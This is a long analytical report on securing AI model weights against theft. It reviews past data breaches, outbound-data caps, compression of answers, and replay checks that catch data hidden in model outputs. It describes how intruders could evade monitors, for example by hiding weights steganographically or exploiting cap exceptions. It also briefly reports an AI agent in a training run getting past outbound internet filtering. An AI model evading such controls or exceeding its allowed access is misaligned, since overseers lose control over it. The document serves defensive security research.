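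The theft from the South Korean courts was larger and much slower. At 1,014 gigabytes, it was almost exactly the size of Mistral Large 4 at 8 bits per parameter. The police found that the earliest malicious program dated from 7 January 2021 and that antivirus software detected the intruders on 9 February 2023. If the theft lasted all 763 days, it averaged 1.3 gigabytes a day, or about 120 kilobits per second. Asia Business Daily's *Personal Information Protection Commission Imposes 200 Million KRW Fine* (2025) reports a shorter period from the privacy regulator, June 2021 to January 2023, which would raise the average to about 1.7 gigabytes a day (own arithmetic).

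Either rate is more than twice the 0.6 gigabytes a day that Brown and colleagues' inputs allow for a service that sends only text. But these rates are averages, and the data may have left in bursts. By the time the police investigated, the courts' detailed security records from the start of the intrusion were gone, and seven of the eight outside servers had no usable traces left. The police recovered only 4.7 gigabytes, or 0.5 per cent of the stolen data.

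The courts recognised signs of a leak only in April 2023, two months after their antivirus software had found the malicious program. An investigator quoted by Asia Business Daily attributed the detection to a software update, since attackers normally check beforehand that the current version won't recognise their program. The software detected the intruders' presence, but only after a terabyte of data had been taken.

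### The early warnings

Several victims had a chance to find the intruders before most or all of the data left. The British Library's monitoring system, for example, blocked suspicious activity on 26 October, two days before the large transfer. The security manager extended the block, scanned for vulnerabilities and watched the activity logs. A second team analysed the logs in detail and found nothing obviously malicious, so it reset the account's password and unblocked it later that day. The Library now believes the activity was reconnaissance for the main attack.

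Its staff responded to the alert but reached the wrong conclusion. Their decision to stop investigating looked reasonable, but it left the attackers free to return.

Medibank's security software sent several alerts to an IT security email inbox around 24 and 25 August 2022, but nobody properly assessed them or passed them on, according to OAIC's *Medibank data breach alleged timeline infographic*. By the regulator's account, the intruder then had access until 13 October and took 520 gigabytes. That averages about 10.6 gigabytes a day over those 49 days, or 1 megabit per second (own arithmetic).

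According to the allegations described in iTnews' *Medibank allegedly missed EDR alerts before data breach*, the alert that finally led Medibank to discover the theft came on 11 October and concerned changed files linked to a flaw in Microsoft's email software. Investigators found suspicious volumes of outgoing data only several days later. As at the British Library, they found the theft in traffic records when they already had a reason to look.

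An alarm on outbound volume might have helped Medibank by giving the security team another kind of evidence. But if it had gone to the same inbox, it could have been handled the same way. The fourth premise of the size argument requires someone to act in time, and these two victims already had alerts that didn't lead to effective action.

The regulator also says the intruder's access ended two days after the October alert. In two days, an intruder could copy about 21 gigabytes at the average rate of the Medibank theft, or 21.6 terabytes at 1 gigabit per second (own arithmetic), which is more than any of the models discussed so far would take up.

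### When the monitoring itself fails

Equifax had a device to inspect its network traffic for malicious activity. The device needed a valid digital certificate, a type of electronic credential, to examine encrypted traffic. According to GAO, the certificate expired about ten months before the breach, and encrypted traffic then passed through without inspection. A congressional report quoted in Sectigo's *Equifax Data Breach Revealed to Be Due to Unknown Certificate Expiration* says the device had been inactive for 19 months. By either account, it wasn't working during the theft.

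On 29 July 2017, an administrator doing routine checks replaced the certificate. Once inspection resumed, they saw system commands that weren't part of normal operations. Equifax blocked the internet addresses behind them and took the affected website offline the next day. The theft had gone on for 76 days, and working monitoring ended it in about a day.

The case is weaker evidence about volume alarms, however, because the device inspected the traffic's contents, and an alarm can count bytes even when a certificate has expired. GAO gives no byte count, but if each of the 145.5 million people had a 200-byte record, the total would be about 29 gigabytes, or 0.4 gigabytes a day (own arithmetic, with an assumed record size). That amount could easily fail to trigger a volume alarm on a busy public website, where Powell's detector also performed worst.

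The theft was probably easier to see inside the network. The attackers ran about 9,000 database queries, far more than normal operations would need, and reached 48 databases unrelated to the website they had entered through. GAO reports that Equifax did not limit how often such queries could run. This supports Powell's advice to monitor connections between public-facing servers and systems that store valuable data. An AI developer could also have a monitoring device in place for many months without it monitoring anything. Harmless test transfers would reveal such a fault before a real theft.

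### The theft that volume gave away

On 18 April 2025, SK Telecom detected signs that an unusually large amount of data was leaving its network. The total was only 9.82 gigabytes, but it included nearly 27 million subscriber identity numbers. Intruders had taken the data from a subscriber database the same day, according to the privacy regulator's timeline, reported by Financial News.

The hackers had been in SK Telecom's network since August 2021. The company found an infected server in 2022 but failed to report it to the authorities. Asia Business Daily reports that the company also confirmed in February 2022 that hackers had accessed the server holding the subscriber data, yet didn't check for abnormal communication or further malicious programs. It didn't monitor its intrusion-detection logs either.

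SK Telecom missed the intruders for more than three and a half years but noticed their data transfer within a day. At the South Korean courts, nobody noticed a terabyte leaving, and a tool that responded to the intruders' presence eventually found them. Both cases fit the earlier calculation, in which detectors of data volume and detectors of intruder presence cover each other's weaknesses, though neither victim had both working well.

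SK Telecom noticed a transfer about one forty-fifth the size of the one the British Library missed, so size alone can't explain the difference. A database of subscriber records probably has little reason to send gigabytes outside the company, so even a small transfer would stand out if someone measured that database's traffic separately. But it isn't clear from the public findings exactly what triggered the detection. SK Telecom may have had a well-designed baseline for normal traffic, or someone may have noticed the transfer by luck.

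Same-day detection came too late for SK Telecom's customers, because the whole database was small and each stolen record is useful on its own. A thief who wants to run a model needs much more data. The 9.82 gigabytes taken from SK Telecom would be less than 1 per cent of Mistral Large 4 at 8 bits per parameter, and about 8 per cent of a 130-gigabyte compressed copy (own arithmetic). An alarm that comes too late to protect personal data could therefore still come early in a theft of weights, though it would help only if someone stopped the transfer.

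### A folder that may have been too large

The CIA task force estimated that an employee took between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. The upper figure is almost 190 times the lower one (own arithmetic). The agency did not monitor user activity on the development network or keep a thorough record of what happened on its servers, so it could neither detect the loss at the time nor measure it afterwards.

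The same investigation contains the most direct historical support for the size argument. The network held a "Gold" folder with the final versions of the hacking tools and their source code. The task force concluded with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have this folder, partly because its size, "several terabytes", "made it harder to export". A frontier model's complete weights may be about as large.

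But the task force gave two other reasons. The folder was better protected than the rest of the network, and WikiLeaks had published tools from another source even though the folder contained newer versions that were easier to use. WikiLeaks's use of the older versions suggests that it lacked the folder but doesn't explain why, whereas the better protection could explain why the thief didn't take it. The estimate of up to 34 terabytes is also several times the folder's size. The case makes it plausible that terabytes deter a thief, but it can't separate the effect of size from that of better protection.

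### A claimed theft of ten petabytes

In April 2026, CNN reported an alleged theft that, if it happened, would be far larger than all six cases. According to Yee's *A hacker has allegedly breached one of China's supercomputers*, someone was trying to sell more than 10 petabytes (10,000 terabytes) of data from a state-run Chinese supercomputer. Experts believed the data came from the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin, which serves more than 6,000 clients, including defence agencies.

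CNN couldn't verify the data's origin or the seller's claims, according to the summary in Slashdot's *Hacker Steals 10 Petabytes of Data From China's Tianjin Supercomputer Center* (2026). Several experts who spoke to CNN initially thought the leak looked genuine. TechRadar's *'FlamingChina' hacker claims to have stolen over 10 petabytes* also called the breach unverified. A later article on arroznegro.club (2026) reports that some security researchers have since doubted the breach.

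A genuine sample would show that the seller had some of the centre's files, but not how much data they had. The seller also had a commercial reason to exaggerate. The claim that the transfer went unnoticed for six months comes from Hacklido's *Data heist of the century*, a much weaker source than CNN. Moving the claimed total in that time would mean sending about 55 terabytes a day, or 5 gigabits per second without a break (own arithmetic).

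If investigators confirmed both the volume and the six months, the case would be a serious counterexample to the size argument, because 10 petabytes is about 6,400 copies of Kimi K3. Even then, a centre that exchanges large research files with thousands of clients might have much more outbound traffic than a well-separated group of inference servers. Until someone confirms the volume, the claim shouldn't count for or against the third premise.

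### Thefts that never enter the record

Data volume revealed one of the six thefts, which is a poor basis for estimating how often volume alarms work. The six were chosen because they have detailed records, so they are not a random sample. Even a random sample of six would give only a rough estimate, because one success in six is consistent with a true rate anywhere from under 1 per cent to 64 per cent (own arithmetic, 95 per cent confidence interval).

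The largest gap in the record is the thefts that nobody discovered. Thieves who publish data or demand a ransom reveal themselves, so their thefts are more likely to be known than those of a government that quietly keeps what it takes. The CIA task force wrote that if a state had taken the agency's tools and not published them, "we might still be unaware of the loss". Police attributed the South Korean court theft to Lazarus, a North Korean group that didn't announce it. The public learned of that theft only through press reports in late 2023, about ten months after the antivirus software had found the intruders.

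Successful defences are also missing from the record. If an alarm cuts off a transfer after the first few megabytes, the victim may have no loss to report and no duty to notify a regulator. The record therefore omits some of the best results for volume alarms as well as some of the worst, and it isn't clear which omission matters more.

The same gaps affect any estimate of the daily chance of being noticed, which Brown and colleagues had to assume. Detection took 763 days in the South Korean courts, which corresponds to a daily chance of about 0.13 per cent, close to their 0.1 per cent. It took 76 days at Equifax, which corresponds to about 1.3 per cent. Their 190-day theft of a compressed model would have a 78 per cent chance of success at the lower rate and an 8 per cent chance at the higher one (own arithmetic). Including thefts that nobody noticed would lower the estimate, while including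 intruders caught before they took anything would raise it.

These thefts show that networks can leak hundreds of gigabytes, and even a terabyte, without the volume alerting anyone in time. But inquiries into these thefts describe missing, broken or neglected monitoring, so the cases offer little evidence about how often this would happen at an AI developer that enforces limits on outbound data, for example by counting the traffic from each inference server and cutting off any unexplained excess.

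None of the six cases involved the weights of a frontier model. If no developer has ever confirmed a theft of such weights over a network, that would be only weak evidence that none has happened. A thief who ran the model privately would have no reason to reveal the copy. Rules on reporting leaks of personal data helped make several of these cases public, but they wouldn't apply to a theft of weights alone. If each successful theft had a one-in-ten chance of becoming public, there would be a 59 per cent chance that five thefts had all stayed secret (own arithmetic, with invented odds).

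## Limits on outbound data

An alarm protects the weights only if someone notices it and acts, and nobody did so soon enough to save the data in any of the six thefts. An upload limit, or cap, is an enforced maximum on how much data can leave the network in a given time, and it works even if nobody notices the theft. If a connection can carry only 100 gigabytes a day, an intruder who controls every server behind it still can't send out more than that.

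### The response window a cap guarantees

The cap determines how long the fastest possible theft takes:

minimum response window = size of the copy ÷ (cap × usable share)

The usable share is the fraction of permitted traffic that an intruder can use to carry stolen data. Under a cap of 100 gigabytes a day, one terabyte takes 10 days to leave if the usable share is 100 per cent, and 100 days if it is 10 per cent.

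Copying the weights takes at least 10 days, provided that the cap works and covers every route out. The 100-day figure is an estimate, because it also depends on how much of the daily allowance the intruder can use without being caught. The intruder probably can't use all of it, partly because customers share the same allowance. If customers normally use 80 of the 100 gigabytes, an intruder who avoids disrupting their service can take 20 gigabytes a day and needs 50 days. Taking more than that would make some customer requests fail.

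A reader raised this point in a comment on Rinberg's blog post *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (2026), asking whether someone would notice if every request to OpenAI failed for 24 hours. Rinberg agreed that an intruder was unlikely to take over all the traffic, and suggested scaling the time by whatever share of it security specialists think realistic. In the Redwood Research post, Greenblatt also expects the share to be low. He thinks even an intruder who had broken into most of the developer's systems would struggle to produce huge amounts of fake traffic for long, or to hide much data in real answers without users noticing.

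The table shows the window for copies of different sizes under a cap of 100 gigabytes a day (own arithmetic).

| Copy | Intruder uses the whole cap | Intruder uses 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 TB, Greenblatt's 2024 guess for a future GPT-6 | 2.7 years | 27 years |
| 1.56 TB, Kimi K3 | 16 days | 156 days |
| 1 TB | 10 days | 100 days |
| 130 GB, a heavily compressed copy | 31 hours | 13 days |
| 200 MB, a private adapter | 3 minutes | 29 minutes |

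The last row refers to a LoRA adapter, a small file of changes that specialises an existing model for a particular task. A company might run a public model with a private adapter, which Rinberg puts at 10 to 200 megabytes. A cap that slows the theft of a frontier model to weeks would barely delay the theft of an adapter. It also doesn't protect research ideas, which RAND notes can leak through low-bandwidth channels.

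Even for large weights, a ten-day window helps only if the defenders use it. Rinberg describes the cap as a way to slow a theft that would otherwise be too fast to stop, so that it lasts days or weeks. Monitoring and response then have to detect and stop it. The thefts from Equifax, Medibank and the South Korean courts lasted between seven weeks and two years, so ten days would not have been enough with the monitoring those victims had.

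### Bursts and growth

A cap has to leave room for busy periods. Suppose a service sends 100 gigabytes on a normal day, and its busiest hour has three times the average traffic. If the developer only limits the connection's speed, it has to allow the peak speed around the clock, or 300 gigabytes a day. The minimum time needed to send out one terabyte is then 3.3 days, compared with 10 days under a cap of 100 gigabytes a day (own arithmetic).

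The developer can add a second ceiling over a longer period, such as a day or a month. Rinberg mentions a common technique called a token bucket, in which "token" means a permission to send data and has nothing to do with words. Permissions accumulate at a steady rate up to a fixed reserve, and every byte sent uses some up. The most that can leave in T days is

reserve + daily rate × T

With a burst reserve of 50 gigabytes and a rate of 100 gigabytes a day, sending one terabyte takes at least 9.5 days, compared with 10 without the reserve, so allowing bursts makes little difference. But a 130-gigabyte copy would take 19 hours instead of 31 (own arithmetic). The reserve therefore has to be small compared with the smallest copy worth stealing. Comparing it with the full file would make the limit look safer than it is.

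Growth in demand is harder to accommodate, because the cap has to rise with it. If demand grows by 0.4 per cent a day, the rate of Google's latest increase, the cap doubles in about six months, and the time needed to steal the weights halves unless the weights grow as fast. A theft that would take 100 days under a fixed cap would take about 84 if the cap rose at this rate throughout (own arithmetic).

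Employees also add to outbound traffic, for example by downloading server logs or the results of large tests. Greenblatt wrote in the comments on the Redwood Research post that staff use could be a high fraction of all outbound data, but he expected the total to be manageable if the developer took precautions with very large logs.

### Why simple, separate hardware is easier to trust

A cap on outbound data only has to count bytes and block traffic once the total reaches a limit, which is simpler than detecting abnormal traffic with monitoring software. An intruder who controls the servers may also be able to influence the data that monitoring software receives. Rinberg estimates that a cap takes fewer than 200 lines of code, or none if the limit is "literally just the width of a wire". For example, a link that physically can't exceed 10 megabits per second carries at most 108 gigabytes a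 day (own arithmetic), regardless of what anyone does to the computers behind it.

Greenblatt considers the main advantage of caps over other security measures to be that a simple device can enforce them. A modern server runs millions of lines of code on a processor that few people fully understand, so nobody can say with confidence that it has no flaws. Engineers can examine a simple, single-purpose device much more thoroughly. If the device takes no instructions from the inference servers, an intruder who breaks into those servers gains no control over it.

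He proposes several layers of such devices. Optical splitters would copy the signal in the outgoing cable to several independent meters. Some of the meters would come from an unusual manufacturing process, in case someone had planted a backdoor in the standard chips. The meters would have no internet connection, only an attached screen for staff to read. The outgoing cables would be too slow to carry the weights in a reasonable time, so the loss would be limited even if all the meters failed. Because far more data comes in than goes out, some of the other cables could be built to carry data only inwards.

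A rule about which connections to allow is more complicated than a count of bytes and can fail in more ways. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that an agent in a training run had got past the outbound filtering, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

The weak point of a simple cap is the people who can change it. A developer that sends weights between sites over the network needs an exception for each transfer. If it lifts the cap on a 100-gigabit connection for one hour, up to 45 terabytes can leave, which is about 29 copies of Kimi K3 (own arithmetic). The guarantee then depends on the software and staff used to approve exceptions, and the simplicity of the device no longer helps. Sending weights by courier avoids this problem because the cap never has to be lifted.

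### Greenblatt's odds and his calculation

In February 2024, Greenblatt put the chance at about 25 per cent that caps could fairly cheaply stop attackers from getting the weights out unless they defeated the data centre's physical security, for instance by carrying out a drive. He thought it about 60 per cent likely that a serious effort to compress answers and restrict uploads would be a useful layer of defence, even without strong guarantees. These are one person's judgements, made after some 30 to 50 hours of thinking about and discussing the subject, and he spent about four hours writing the post.

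The 25 per cent depends on whether a model's entire output over its lifetime can be smaller than its weights. If so, a developer could set a lifetime ceiling that no theft of the full weights would fit under. Greenblatt illustrated this with a hypothetical GPT-6, years before OpenAI released a model of that name:

- He assumed that GPT-4's weights take up 10^12 bytes and that each new generation has ten times as many parameters. GPT-6 would then take up 10^14 bytes, or 100 terabytes.
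- For an obviously enormous amount of output, he imagined that GPT-6 writes a short book of 100,000 tokens for each of 8 billion people, which makes 8 × 10^14 tokens.
- If the developer could compress the text to 0.1 bits per token, the books would take up 8 × 10^13 bits, or 10^13 bytes. That is a tenth of the size of the weights.

The books are the same size as the weights when compressed to 1 bit per token, but 32 times as large when uncompressed, at four bytes per token (own arithmetic). The case for a lifetime ceiling therefore depends on compression, even for a 100-terabyte model.

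The output he imagined no longer looks enormous. All of Google's products together write that many tokens in four months at their May 2026 rate, if one token in sixteen is output. Weights have also grown less than he assumed. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, and Anthropic's phrase "multi-terabyte" suggests a size closer to that than to 100 terabytes. At 0.1 bits per token, the books would be 6.4 times as large as the weights of a model of Kimi K3's size, and at 1 bit per token they would be 64 times as large (own arithmetic).

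Greenblatt warned that more efficient algorithms could make GPT-6 much smaller than his estimate. In a later comment, he wrote that the trend towards smaller models made the strategy look "somewhat less compelling". His example was o1-mini, a small OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. He guessed, with very low confidence, that it had 100 billion parameters. But he thought the change mattered less than it seemed, because reasoning models generate many tokens that users don't need to receive.

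A ceiling several times the size of the weights can still be useful. If the permitted output is 6.4 times the size of the weights and an intruder can use 10 per cent of it, the intruder can take 64 per cent of the weights over the model's lifetime (own arithmetic). But an intruder who first compressed the weights to half their size could take all of them. This weaker protection falls under Greenblatt's 60 per cent claim, because it depends on estimates of what an intruder can do.

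### Compressing the legitimate answers

A developer can't set the cap below what its customers need, but it can make the same answers take up fewer bits. Greenblatt's scheme does this with a weaker model whose loss the developer could accept. The inner data centre holds both models, and the outer data centre, which deals with users, holds only the weaker one.

1. The outer data centre passes the user's prompt inwards, and the strong model writes an answer.
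2. For each token of the answer, the weaker model calculates how likely it was to come next. The inner data centre encodes the answer using these probabilities and sends out the code.
3. The outer data centre runs the same weaker model on the same prompt, gets the same probabilities and uses them to turn the code back into the exact answer.

The encoding method, arithmetic coding, uses few bits for tokens to which the weaker model gave a high probability. A token with probability p takes about −log₂(p) bits, which is 1 bit for a probability of one half and 6.6 bits for 1 per cent. For the average to be 0.1 bits per token, the weaker model would typically have to give a probability of about 93 per cent to the token the strong model produced (own arithmetic).

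Fabien Roger tested the idea for Greenblatt's post. He trained a larger model on answers to ordinary instructions, trained a smaller one to imitate the larger one's answers, and measured how well the smaller model predicted new answers from the larger one. With those predictions, encoding the answers would take less than 1 bit per token. That figure fell as both models grew with the gap between them held constant, but Greenblatt thought it unlikely to go below 0.1 bits without further measures, such as training the strong model to write in a way the weaker one can predict. The larger model in the test always chose its most likely next token, which makes text easier to predict than the more varied answers that many services give.

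*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) measured compression on a larger scale. The table gives the compressed size as a fraction of the original for four approaches, with no compression for comparison. The last column gives the minimum time it would take to steal one terabyte if the answers totaled one terabyte a day before compression and the cap exactly matched their compressed size (own arithmetic).

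| Approach | Tested on | Compressed ÷ original | Minimum time for 1 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | – | 1 | 1 day |
| Exact text, general 7-billion-parameter model | Real chatbot conversations | 0.18 | 5.6 days |
| Same model with an adapter for the topic | Real chatbot conversations | 0.10 | 10 days |
| Short rewrite of the answer, then compression | Competition mathematics | 0.039 | 26 days |
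| Ten yes-or-no answers | Mathematics, science and code | 0.0006 to 0.004 | 250 days or more, if it always worked |

The two exact-text approaches are the most practical because users get every word the strong model wrote. The adapters specialise the compressing model in topics such as code or business writing. The fraction was 0.09 with the right adapter and 0.10 when software chose the adapter from the prompt alone, although it chose the right one only 55 per cent of the time. On a second collection of conversations, the fraction with the right adapter was also 0.10.

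These fractions compare the size of the code with that of tokens stored as numbers, which take about 15 bits each for the model used. A fraction of 0.10 therefore means roughly 1.5 bits per token, 15 times the 0.1 bits Greenblatt hoped for. Plain text takes about 32 bits per token, so the 5.4 terabytes of text that OpenAI's APIs might send out each day would still shrink to about 250 gigabytes. The minimum time to steal a 1.5-terabyte model through the whole service would rise from 7 hours to 6 days, and stealing it through one of ten equal sites would take at least 59 days (own arithmetic).

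Real services would gain less from this compression. The inner and outer data centres have to calculate identical probabilities, and Rinberg and colleagues warn that tiny numerical differences between machines can make an answer impossible to decode. Live answers also have to be sent in many small messages. Greenblatt suggests combining ten tokens for each of 128 users in one message, which would contain 16 bytes of content at 0.1 bits per token. Standard internet addressing adds at least 40 bytes to every message, so he would replace the usual protocol with a purpose-built one.

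The other two approaches change what the user receives. For the short rewrites, Rinberg and colleagues told the model to restate its answer as succinctly as possible while keeping enough to infer the correct result. The rewrites were about a quarter of the original length, but without stock phrases they were harder to predict per character, so the total saving was only about twofold. A short rewrite may be fine for a mathematics problem with one right answer, but a student who wanted the explanation would lose most of it.

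In the most extreme approach, a small model, Claude Haiku, attempts a problem and asks ten yes-or-no questions about its own attempt. The large model, Claude Opus, answers each with a single bit, and Haiku revises its solution. Of the problems that Haiku first got wrong and Opus could solve, this corrected 7 to 72 per cent, depending on the test.

Much of that improvement didn't come from Opus. As a control, Rinberg and colleagues had Haiku answer its own questions, which transfers no information. Haiku corrected 19 per cent of its mistakes on grade-school word problems this way, against 23 per cent with Opus's help. On algebra and competition mathematics, it did slightly better alone. Opus's answers added at most about nine percentage points on any of the eight tests, so the tiny fractions in the table overstate how much of a strong model's ability ten bits can carry.

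They suggest arranging models in tiers, with the strictest cap on the most capable model and weaker models writing the full text for users. They acknowledge that this may add nothing if every model beyond a certain level is extremely dangerous, since the weaker models would then need strict caps too.

None of these methods would work for a service that sends out images or video, because such files are already compressed and a weaker language model can't predict them. A cap high enough for Google's estimated 185 terabytes of images a day would allow the weights of a 1.5-terabyte model to leave in 12 minutes (own arithmetic). Putting image generation on separate servers solves this unless a single model produces both text and images. In that case, the developer could have the model write a description for a less sensitive image model to draw, but the pictures would probably be worse.

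### What Anthropic has put in place

The preliminary controls on outbound data in Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) are looser than Greenblatt's limit. Anthropic didn't publish a number, so outsiders can't calculate the minimum time a theft would take. The company wanted the controls eventually to withstand an attacker who had otherwise significantly compromised its systems. It also wrote that it might have to move weights to networks with no outside connection, and described the limits as a step toward that. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report again lists outbound limits among the protections for its weights.

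These controls were not meant to stop the attackers best able to defeat them. Besides the state attackers and insiders mentioned earlier, the rules behind the controls exclude about ten non-state groups with state-level resources. Anthropic reasoned that testing should confirm that a model at this level wouldn't add much to what such attackers can already do. This reasoning becomes weaker as models become more capable.

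Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" to its security controls in general as one of its next steps. Exceptions to outbound limits matter because a single one can let out a whole model in minutes.

Rented sites are another potential gap. Anthropic requires outside companies that host its models to have equivalent security. Its examples include code review, access approval, logging and penetration testing, but not outbound limits. A cloud company owns the cables, so it would probably have to install and operate the limiting device itself, and the developer would have to trust it to do so.

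### What the security standards ask for

RAND's 2024 report set out five security levels for model weights, from SL1, which protects against amateurs, to SL5, which protects against the most capable states. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) lists 262 controls for reaching the middle level, which protects against organised cybercrime and insider threats. RAND adapted the controls from a general catalogue by NIST, the American standards institute, and designed them so that a developer can introduce them in stages within six to 12 months. They address 31 attack methods that RAND considers highly feasible.

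Thiergart and colleagues build their SL5 draft on the same catalogue. To prevent exfiltration, NIST suggests measures such as analysing traffic for unusual volumes and disconnecting networks that don't need to be connected. The draft adds its hardware limit on bandwidth in case everything else fails, and keeps monitoring in place alongside it. It also keeps NIST's requirement to test regularly whether data can get out, which would help reveal whether the limit had stopped working.

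The draft's assumption that models are much larger than their outputs makes more sense for its intended use. The draft is mainly meant for a developer that is close to automating its own AI research and earns more by using its best model for that research than by serving customers. The network has no outside connections, so the cap doesn't need to allow for public traffic. A company that wanted to sell access to the same model over the internet could not follow the draft as written.

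Researchers outside the enclave still need results, and the draft suggests ways to reduce how much data they need. The developer can move data-heavy work inside the enclave, discard the model's reasoning before sending an answer, or summarise results before sending them. It can also have the protected model write only the plan for an experiment and have less capable models outside carry it out. Each measure allows a lower cap on outbound data, but moving more work inside also gives more software and people access to the systems around the weights.

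Using several sites weakens the guarantee, because their allowances add up. If ten enclaves each have a cap of 100 gigabytes a day, an intruder who has broken into all of them can take a terabyte in one day. A shared ceiling would prevent this, but the sites' devices would have to communicate, which would make them more complex. The draft forbids direct network links between enclaves. For training across sites, it speculatively suggests that each site could train separately and exchange updates once a day on physical media.

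The draft doesn't give a number for the cap either. It lists the thresholds among its open questions, to be worked out from the size of the model and the expected attacker. Suppose a developer wants a 1.5-terabyte model to take at least two years to steal, even if the intruder uses the entire allowance. The cap is then about 2 gigabytes a day, enough for roughly 500 million tokens of plain text, or 11 billion if they are compressed to 1.5 bits each. That could supply a large research staff, but OpenAI's APIs send out more than 100 times that larger number every day. If the intruder needs only a 130-gigabyte copy, stealing it under the same cap would take 63 days. To make that theft take two years, the developer would have to cut the allowance to about 45 million tokens of plain text a day (own arithmetic).

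## Checking model outputs for hidden data

A cap on outbound data slows a theft but doesn't reveal it. A byte counter can reveal a theft only if the stolen data adds to normal traffic, and an intruder who controls an inference server may be able to hide the data in the model's answers instead, a technique called steganography. A language model usually has several reasonable ways to continue a sentence, and the server's choice among them can carry information to an accomplice who poses as a customer. The altered answers can be as long as unaltered ones and go to customers who asked for them, so byte counts, token counts and destinations all look normal.

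An intruder who hides data this way loses most of the connection's capacity. A server that could send any token from a vocabulary of 65,536 would send log₂(65,536) = 16 bits with each one, roughly the maximum that Rinberg and colleagues use in their 2025 paper on verifying answers. Natural-looking text can carry only about as much information as its wording contains, which was around 1.5 bits per token in the compression tests described earlier. At that rate, one terabyte takes 5.3 trillion tokens, about as many as OpenAI's APIs send out in four days (own arithmetic).

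### Filters that read the text

An early proposal was to have a second, smaller language model read everything that leaves. Adam Karvonen described it in 2024 in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*. Perplexity measures how badly a text surprises a model:

perplexity = e^(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model assigned to each token that actually came next. If every token has a probability of one quarter, the perplexity is 4. Weights written out as random-looking tokens would have a perplexity in the thousands or higher, so the filter could block or flag them.

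Karvonen meant the filter to work together with an upload limit, so that the filter could be wrong quite often without letting the weights out quickly. If the developer let 100 megabytes of flagged text through each day to avoid annoying customers, two terabytes of weights would still take 20,000 days to leave that way. The filter could also run after the answers had gone out, so it wouldn't slow the service down.

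The proposal relied on the difficulty of making so much data look like natural language. Rinberg and colleagues cite a cryptographic result from 2002 that undermines this assumption. For any efficient filter, there is in principle a way to hide data in text so that the filter flags it hardly more often than text with nothing hidden. The scheme in the proof is inefficient, but they note that existing methods for language models hide nearly as much data as the text can hold.

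A filter also has to tolerate strange text that customers legitimately request. A list of random numbers is much harder to predict than a list of consecutive ones, even if neither contains hidden data. Average predictability is also easy to match. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), a paper on checking that a company really runs the model it advertises, tested a detector based on cross-entropy, the logarithm of perplexity. When the researchers adjusted a single setting on a degraded model so that its average cross-entropy matched the original's, the detector did little better than guessing.

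These filters check whether a text is plausible, and a model could plausibly have written a vast number of different answers. A developer can run a stricter check because it has the model and can work out which answer the server should have sent.

### Replaying a sample of answers

A language model gives every possible next token a score. The server then picks one using random numbers, so that the model doesn't always give the same answer. One common method adds a random number to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. A formula generates the random numbers from a value called the seed, and the same seed always produces the same numbers. For a given model, prompt, settings and seed, there should therefore be only one correct token at each position.

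Replay verification uses this as follows.

1. The gateway records each prompt, the answer that went out and the seed, along with the exact versions of the model and the software.
2. A trusted system secretly picks a random sample of these records.
3. An isolated verification server with its own copy of the model reads the prompt and the recorded answer.
4. At each position, the verification server uses the seed to calculate which token should have come next, and compares it with the token that the customer received.
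5. The security team investigates if the differences exceed what it would expect from honest servers.

The verification server reads the recorded answer and checks each token against the words that preceded it. If the server wrote a new answer instead, one different word early on would change everything after it, and the two texts could no longer be compared. Reading is also faster, because the processors can work on all positions at once. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that a server can read three to ten times as many tokens per second as it can write.

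The developer needs to replay only a small part of its traffic. If 1 per cent of answers carry hidden data, a random sample of 460 answers has a 99 per cent chance of including at least one, however many answers the service sends. If only one answer in 10,000 does, the sample has to be about 46,000 for the same chance (own arithmetic). The sample has to be secret, since an intruder who knew which answers the developer would check could hide data only in the others.

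The size of the weights helps the defender even when they are hidden in ordinary answers and no extra bytes leave the network. At 1.5 hidden bits per token, a 130-gigabyte copy would take about 1.7 billion answers of 400 tokens. A developer that replayed one answer in a million would check around 1,700 of them (own arithmetic). It would still have to recognise an altered answer, which is difficult because unaltered answers don't match their replays perfectly either.

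### Why honest servers disagree

Computers round the result of each calculation, so the order of the calculations can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 1.004 to 1.00 after each addition, so the total is 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, then adds 1.00 and rounds 1.008 to 1.01.

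AI processors split long sums into parts and add them in parallel. The order depends on the type of chip, the software and how many other customers' requests the server is handling. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing the number of requests processed together, the number of processors or the processor version can significantly change the answers, even when the server always picks the most likely token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, notes that commercial services aren't repeatable with this setting either. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,000 identical requests to one large open model with this setting produced 80 different answers.

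Rounding usually changes the choice of token only if two candidates are almost tied. In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched when the verifier knew the seed, and where the two servers differed, there were typically only two or three candidates. Mixture-of-experts models can be noisier because a tiny numerical difference may send a token to a different expert, and the choice of expert can also depend on other customers' requests.

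This noise limits what replay can detect. A mismatch caused by noise looks the same as a deliberate one if both occur at a near-tie. An intruder whose changes resemble noise can therefore keep leaking a little data, and the developer can only minimize that amount.

Karvonen and colleagues show how much detection depends on the noise level. They scored each token by the gap between its total and that of the token the verifier would have chosen, so a match scores zero, and averaged the scores over many tokens. They could tell almost perfectly within 300 tokens whether a server was running a cruder 4-bit version of a model. Subtler changes took thousands of tokens to detect. When they pooled honest runs from two types of processor for one mixture-of-experts model, they could not distinguish the smallest changes they tested from the noise. When the verifier used the same processors and software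 as the server, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect those changes.

They also tested a more sensitive check that compares the model's internal numbers, and it identified the 4-bit version from two tokens. But this check doesn't protect against hidden data, because a server can compute the correct internal numbers for any text, including text it has altered. Only a comparison that uses the seed can show whether the server altered the choice of words.

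### A limit on what can hide in the noise

Rinberg and colleagues turn the noise into a limit on how much data can leak. Their score for each token is the likelihood that an honest server would have sent it, given the seed and a normal amount of rounding error. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues, whose 2026 paper builds on this work, write the score as

score = ln Φ(−gap ÷ (σ × √2))

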